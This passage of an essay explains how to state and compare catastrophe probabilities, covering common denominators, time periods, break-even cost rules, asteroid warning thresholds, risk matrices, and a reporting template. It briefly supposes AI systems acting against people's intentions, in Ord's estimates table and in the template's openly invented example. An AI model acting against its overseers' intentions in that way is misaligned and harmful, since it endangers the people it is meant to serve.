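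Writers who use the same denominator throughout avoid both problems. Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years show how much easier the comparison becomes:

| Cause of existential catastrophe | As "1 in X" | Chances in a million |
|---|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | about 33,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
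| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The size of the shared denominator may also matter. Gong and colleagues found no significant difference between outcomes per 100 babies and per 77,000 babies, but the test was weak because each person answered both versions in a row and could repeat the first answer. The published wording also contains an error, since one version mentions 770 disabled babies where 7,700 would match the other.

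A common denominator helps people compare existing estimates, but it doesn't help people who have no settled estimate, who probably included many of the surveyed college graduates. Before recording an answer, researchers could ask people to give their estimate as both a percentage and a number of chances in a million, and to explain any mismatch.

Words for probability should always appear with numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "unlikely" as a chance of 0 to 33 percent, so the word covers both a 10 percent risk and a 30 percent risk. Schneider and colleagues report that readers interpreted the panel's terms more accurately when the numbers appeared beside them throughout the text than when the definitions were in a separate table.

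### Stating the period

The period over which a risk is stated can affect how people respond to it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) told some people the risk of an accident on a single car trip and others the risk over a lifetime of driving. About 10 percent of the first group expected to use their seat belts more, compared with 39 percent of the second. Support for a law requiring protection such as seat belts or air bags was 54 percent in the first group and 78 percent in the second. These were stated intentions, and the researchers did not know whether they would last.

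Studies of flood risk found similar results. A 1 percent yearly chance of a flood adds up to about 26 percent over 30 years. Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher (2006) found that people saw more danger when they read about the risk over a long period rather than over one year. Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther (2020) ran six experiments with real incentives and found that people bought more protection when they saw the cumulative risk. The effect persisted as people made repeated decisions and saw the results.

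Stating a risk over a longer period makes people more cautious, but it does not always help them tell risks apart. Chaudhry and her colleagues found that people became less sensitive to the size of the probability when the period was very long. Someone who sees that several dangers are likely over a lifetime may want protection against all of them, even where it costs too much.

A report should give both the yearly risk and the total risk, and state costs for the same periods. Suppose a disaster that would cost $1 trillion has a 10 percent chance of happening over a century, and a precaution that costs $1 billion a year would prevent it. The yearly risk is about 0.105 percent, so the precaution prevents an expected loss of about $1.05 billion a year, slightly more than it costs. People who compare the yearly cost with the expected loss over the whole century, $100 billion, will wrongly conclude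 that the benefit is 100 times the cost.

### Showing risks side by side

A number is hard to judge without something to compare it with. The behavioral scientist Christopher Hsee showed this in 1996 with two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. The number of entries usually matters more than the cover, but few people know whether 10,000 is a lot until they can compare it with 20,000.

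Like the number of entries, a 10 percent risk of catastrophe is easier to judge by comparison. On its own, it may affect people less than a vivid story does, but its size is obvious next to a 3 percent risk and a 0.1 percent risk of the same event. Comparison can also lower the priority people give to a risk, as it did when the Americans in Coleman's research ranked preventing extinction against other issues.

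Comparing risk estimates is useful only if they measure the same kind of event. Ord's 5 percent estimate for nuclear war, which Shulman and Thornley used, is the chance of a full-scale war. He puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. A chart that put the 5 percent beside his 10 percent for existential catastrophe from AI would make nuclear war look half as likely as AI to cause one, when he thinks it is a hundred times less likely.

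Whoever writes the list can also influence the result. A 10 percent risk looks enormous beside the risk of an asteroid impact and modest beside the chance of another pandemic like Covid-19. Hsee and Jiao Zhang (2004) found that side-by-side comparison can make people care about differences that would hardly affect them in practice. A fair list needs a rule for which risks to include, such as every risk that competes for the same budget, and should show what money could do about each one.

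### The break-even probability

People who disagree about a probability can sometimes agree on what to do by asking how high it would have to be. Meteorologists call the method for simple cases the cost-loss rule. If a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that has probability *p*, the expected loss without it is *pL*. Taking the precaution is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than *C*, which means

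*p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

The break-even probability is the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose a fruit grower hears that there is a 10 percent chance of a frost that would destroy a $200,000 crop. Heaters would save the crop and cost $12,000 to run for the night. The break-even probability is 12,000 ÷ 200,000, or 6 percent, so the grower should run them. If they cost $30,000, the break-even probability would be 15 percent and the grower should accept the risk. Wording the forecast as "a 90 percent chance of no frost" doesn't change either decision. At $12,000, for example, the heaters are worth running whenever the chance of no frost is below 94 percent.

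Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) tested a problem of this kind in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions*. Participants managed a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to pay $1,000 for salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the roads froze, so the break-even probability was about 17 percent. Those who received probabilities made the right choice more often than those who received only a temperature forecast, both when salting was worthwhile and when it was not. The result is therefore evidence of better decisions and not just more caution. Advice about whether to salt did not help by itself, but participants who received both the advice and the probability did best.

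Most precautions against catastrophe remove only part of the risk. If a precaution removes a fraction *f* of it, the rule becomes

*p* > *C* ÷ (*f* × *L*).

Suppose the US government considers spending $100 billion on AI safety. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3.3 quadrillion. The table leaves out foreigners, future generations and when the loss would occur.

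| Fraction of the risk removed | Break-even probability | Worth buying at a 10 percent risk? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.3% | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30.3% | No |

Two officials who put the risk at 5 percent and 30 percent should give the same answer in every row. Their disagreement about the probability should not affect the decision, but a little evidence about what the program would achieve could settle it.

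The rule has several limits. The fraction *f* is often harder to estimate than the probability, and small changes in it can reverse the answer. People who count future generations will use a much larger loss, so their break-even probability will be much lower. The cost should include any benefits given up, which may be the largest part of the cost of pausing AI development. The rule also doesn't show which of two programs that pass to fund first, or whether to do more research before funding either.

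### Thresholds agreed in advance

A group can decide beforehand what it will do when a risk reaches a certain level. Such an action threshold keeps the wording of a particular headline from swaying the decision. Planetary defense is the clearest example. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) counted 2,221 known objects with some chance of hitting Earth, nearly all of them tiny, and that is too many to hold an emergency meeting about each one.

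Two international groups set the rules. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) tracks asteroids and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that could send a spacecraft. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* gives three triggers:

| Response | Probability of impact | Size | Time until impact |
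|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 meters | No limit |
| Governments begin planning on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 meters | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning possible missions | Above 1% | Above 50 meters | Within 50 years |

SMPAG describes the 1 percent level as a compromise between alarming people too much and warning them too late, and as a number that people and governments can understand. It chose 10 percent for planning on the ground because it expected astronomers to know which regions lay along the possible path by the time the probability was that high. The space agencies can start planning at a lower probability because a mission takes years to prepare. The groups did not derive these figures from costs and losses.

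Asteroid 2024 YR4 was the first real test. A telescope in Chile discovered it on December 27, 2024, and early calculations gave it about a 0.05 percent chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. By late January the estimate had passed 1 percent. On January 29, IAWN put the chance at 1.3 percent in its warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*, no asteroid had met the criteria for such a warning since the 2015 UN resolution on the system.

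The asteroid seemed to be 40 to 90 meters wide, so it was unclear whether it passed the 50-meter threshold for mission planning. SMPAG discussed it on January 31 and decided it was too early for immediate action. The agencies met again the next week, when the estimated chance of impact was 1.6 percent, and considered it premature to recommend specific missions. In practice, the threshold committed them to studying the problem together but left them free to decide what to do about it.

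The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1 percent on February 18 and fell below 1 percent two days later (Borzych, 2025, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*). IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004 percent on February 24. The estimate never came near the 10 percent threshold, so governments had no agreed reason to start planning on the ground. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that observations from February 2026 have since ruled out an impact on Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

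This alarm was not a mistake, because a well-founded 1.3 percent estimate should end in an all-clear about 99 times in 100. By the averaging rule in Lee's letter, the estimate had at most a 13 percent chance of ever rising to 10 percent, because 13 percent of 10 percent is 1.3 percent. Journalists still kept asking why the number changed, according to Borzych. To avoid ever announcing a danger that later disappeared, a warning system would have to wait until the danger was nearly certain.

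Borzych found that officials sent the required notices even though wildfires had forced most of NASA's orbit analysts to evacuate and a new US administration unfamiliar with the procedures had just taken office. This is good evidence that the procedure is reliable, but weaker evidence that thresholds produce good priorities, because it is one case and nobody knows what the agencies would have done without thresholds.

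The rules do not account for how destructive an asteroid would be once it passes the size limit. Read literally, they require a warning about an 11-meter rock with a 1.1 percent chance of impact but not about a 10-kilometer asteroid with a 0.9 percent chance of ending civilization. Astronomers would surely raise the alarm anyway, but they would have to rely on judgment rather than the thresholds. The rules also cover only impacts on Earth. The estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon rose to 4.3 percent, higher than the peak for Earth, and IAWN's *Summary* (2026) confirms that lunar impacts do not require formal alerts.

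In a current exercise, IAWN's *Update on Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2026 PDC27* (2026) gives a fictional asteroid a 19 percent chance of hitting Earth on July 10, 2038, and an 81 percent chance of passing safely. If it hits, there is a roughly even chance of damage to populated areas, so the total chance of such damage is about 10 percent. *Impact Risk Assessment* (Wheeler, Coates and colleagues, 2026) also separates the risk if the asteroid hits from the overall risk, estimating that an impact would affect 26,000 people on average, or about 5,000 after allowing for the chance of a miss. IAWN also states when astronomers can next observe the asteroid and that the estimated chance of impact is more likely to fall below 1 percent than rise to 100 percent.

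AI risk is much harder to fit into such a system. Three centers independently calculate an asteroid's orbit and usually get similar results, while AI experts' risk estimates can differ a hundredfold. If a 10 percent estimate triggered strict regulation, forecasters who opposed the regulation would have a reason to answer 9 percent, and those who favored it a reason to answer 11. Governments could instead base thresholds on things both sides can check, such as whether an AI system has passed a particular test of dangerous abilities. They would have to agree beforehand on how much danger passing implies.

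### Why risk matrices can reverse the ranking

Governments and companies often put risks on a grid, with likelihood on one axis and harm on the other. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

His argument holds even for a grid with four squares. Suppose the worst possible loss is $100 million, and a probability above 50 percent or a loss above $50 million counts as high. A risk is low if neither is high, medium if one is and high if both are. A 40 percent chance of losing $35 million is then a low risk, with an expected loss of $14 million. A 70 percent chance of losing $5 million is a medium risk, although its expected loss is only $3.5 million, so an office that dealt with medium risks first would start with the smaller expected loss.

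This can happen throughout a list. In both examples, the probability (in percent) and the loss (as a percentage of $100 million) add up to 75. In any list that fits this pattern, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so choosing at random would be better than following the matrix. Cox showed that the danger of misranking is greatest when more harmful events are less likely, which is common among the disasters that governments plan for.

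The UK government's National Risk Register (2023) uses a grid with five levels on each axis. One likelihood level runs from 5 to 25 percent, so a 10 percent risk could more than double without moving. For deaths, the fourth level of impact runs from 201 to 1,000 and the fifth starts above 1,000. Consider two invented disasters, judged by deaths alone:

| | Chance | Deaths | Position on the grid | Expected deaths |
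|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster A | 24% | 900 | Likelihood 4, impact 4 | 216 |
| Disaster B | 6% | 1,100 | Likelihood 4, impact 5 | 66 |

Disaster A would kill more than three times as many people on average as Disaster B, but Disaster B looks worse on the grid. The top level of impact also has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same impact rating as one that killed everyone in the country.

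The register's grid also combines likelihoods over different periods, two years for malicious attacks and five years for other risks. A 10 percent chance is about 5.1 percent a year over two years, but about 2.1 percent a year over five. The register lists AI among its long-term "chronic" risks, which do not appear on the grid.

Matrices can still help officials notice a danger they had forgotten, and they take little time to read. Each level in the UK register covers numbers roughly five times as large as the level below, which keeps the worst errors smaller than they would be with Cox's four squares. But two risks in the same square can still differ about 25-fold in expected deaths, and the grid doesn't show what prevention would cost or achieve. Officials dividing a budget should write down the underlying numbers, with ranges where they are unsure, and compare those.

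### A template for a 10 percent risk

The exercise notice for the fictional asteroid lists its main facts in a short table. An analyst could report AI risk the same way. The estimates in this example are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Event | AI systems acting against people's intentions kill all humans. The estimate excludes deliberate misuse. |
| Probability | 10 percent (10 chances in 100), with a 90 percent chance that this event does not happen. |
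| Period | 2027 to 2056. This is about 0.35 percent a year if the risk is constant. |
| Condition | Safety spending stays at its present level and governments pass no major new laws. With no safety work at all, the risk would be 14 percent. |
| Robustness | This is one analyst's judgment, without records of similar events. The analyst sees an 80 percent chance that next year's estimate will be between 6 and 15 percent. |
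| Current spending | $100 million a year worldwide on research to prevent this event. |
| Effect of more spending | Another $100 million a year for ten years would lower the risk to 9.8 percent. The reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to half a percentage point. |

A reader can use these entries to check a recommendation. If 8 billion people were at risk, the extra $1 billion would save 16 million lives on average, or one life for about $63. That is far below the $5,000 that GiveWell's charities need to save a life. A reader who agrees that the program would remove a fiftieth of the risk, but thinks the risk is 5 percent, can halve the benefit and reach the same conclusion. A reader who thinks the research would achieve nothing should reject the program. Both readers can then see that they disagree because of the last row, not the probability.

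The recommendation belongs in a separate sentence below the table. The template is meant for prevention budgets. A decision about whether to build or delay AI would need another row for the benefits people would gain or lose.

Filling in every row can make a guess look like a measurement. The 9.8 percent in the last row is probably the least reliable number in the table, although its decimal point makes it look the most precise. An analyst who has no idea what more spending would achieve should write "unknown" in that row and suggest research that might provide an estimate. Some readers also won't finish a long form, and a journalist may quote only the second row.

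Nobody seems to have tested whether a template like this makes priorities more consistent. Researchers could ask officials to divide a fixed budget among several risks, describing one risk to some officials as "10 percent catastrophe" and to others as "90 percent safe". Half of each group would also see the full template. The researchers should also vary the true effect of the spending. If the template works, officials who see it should set similar budgets under both wordings and give less money to a program when its effect is smaller.
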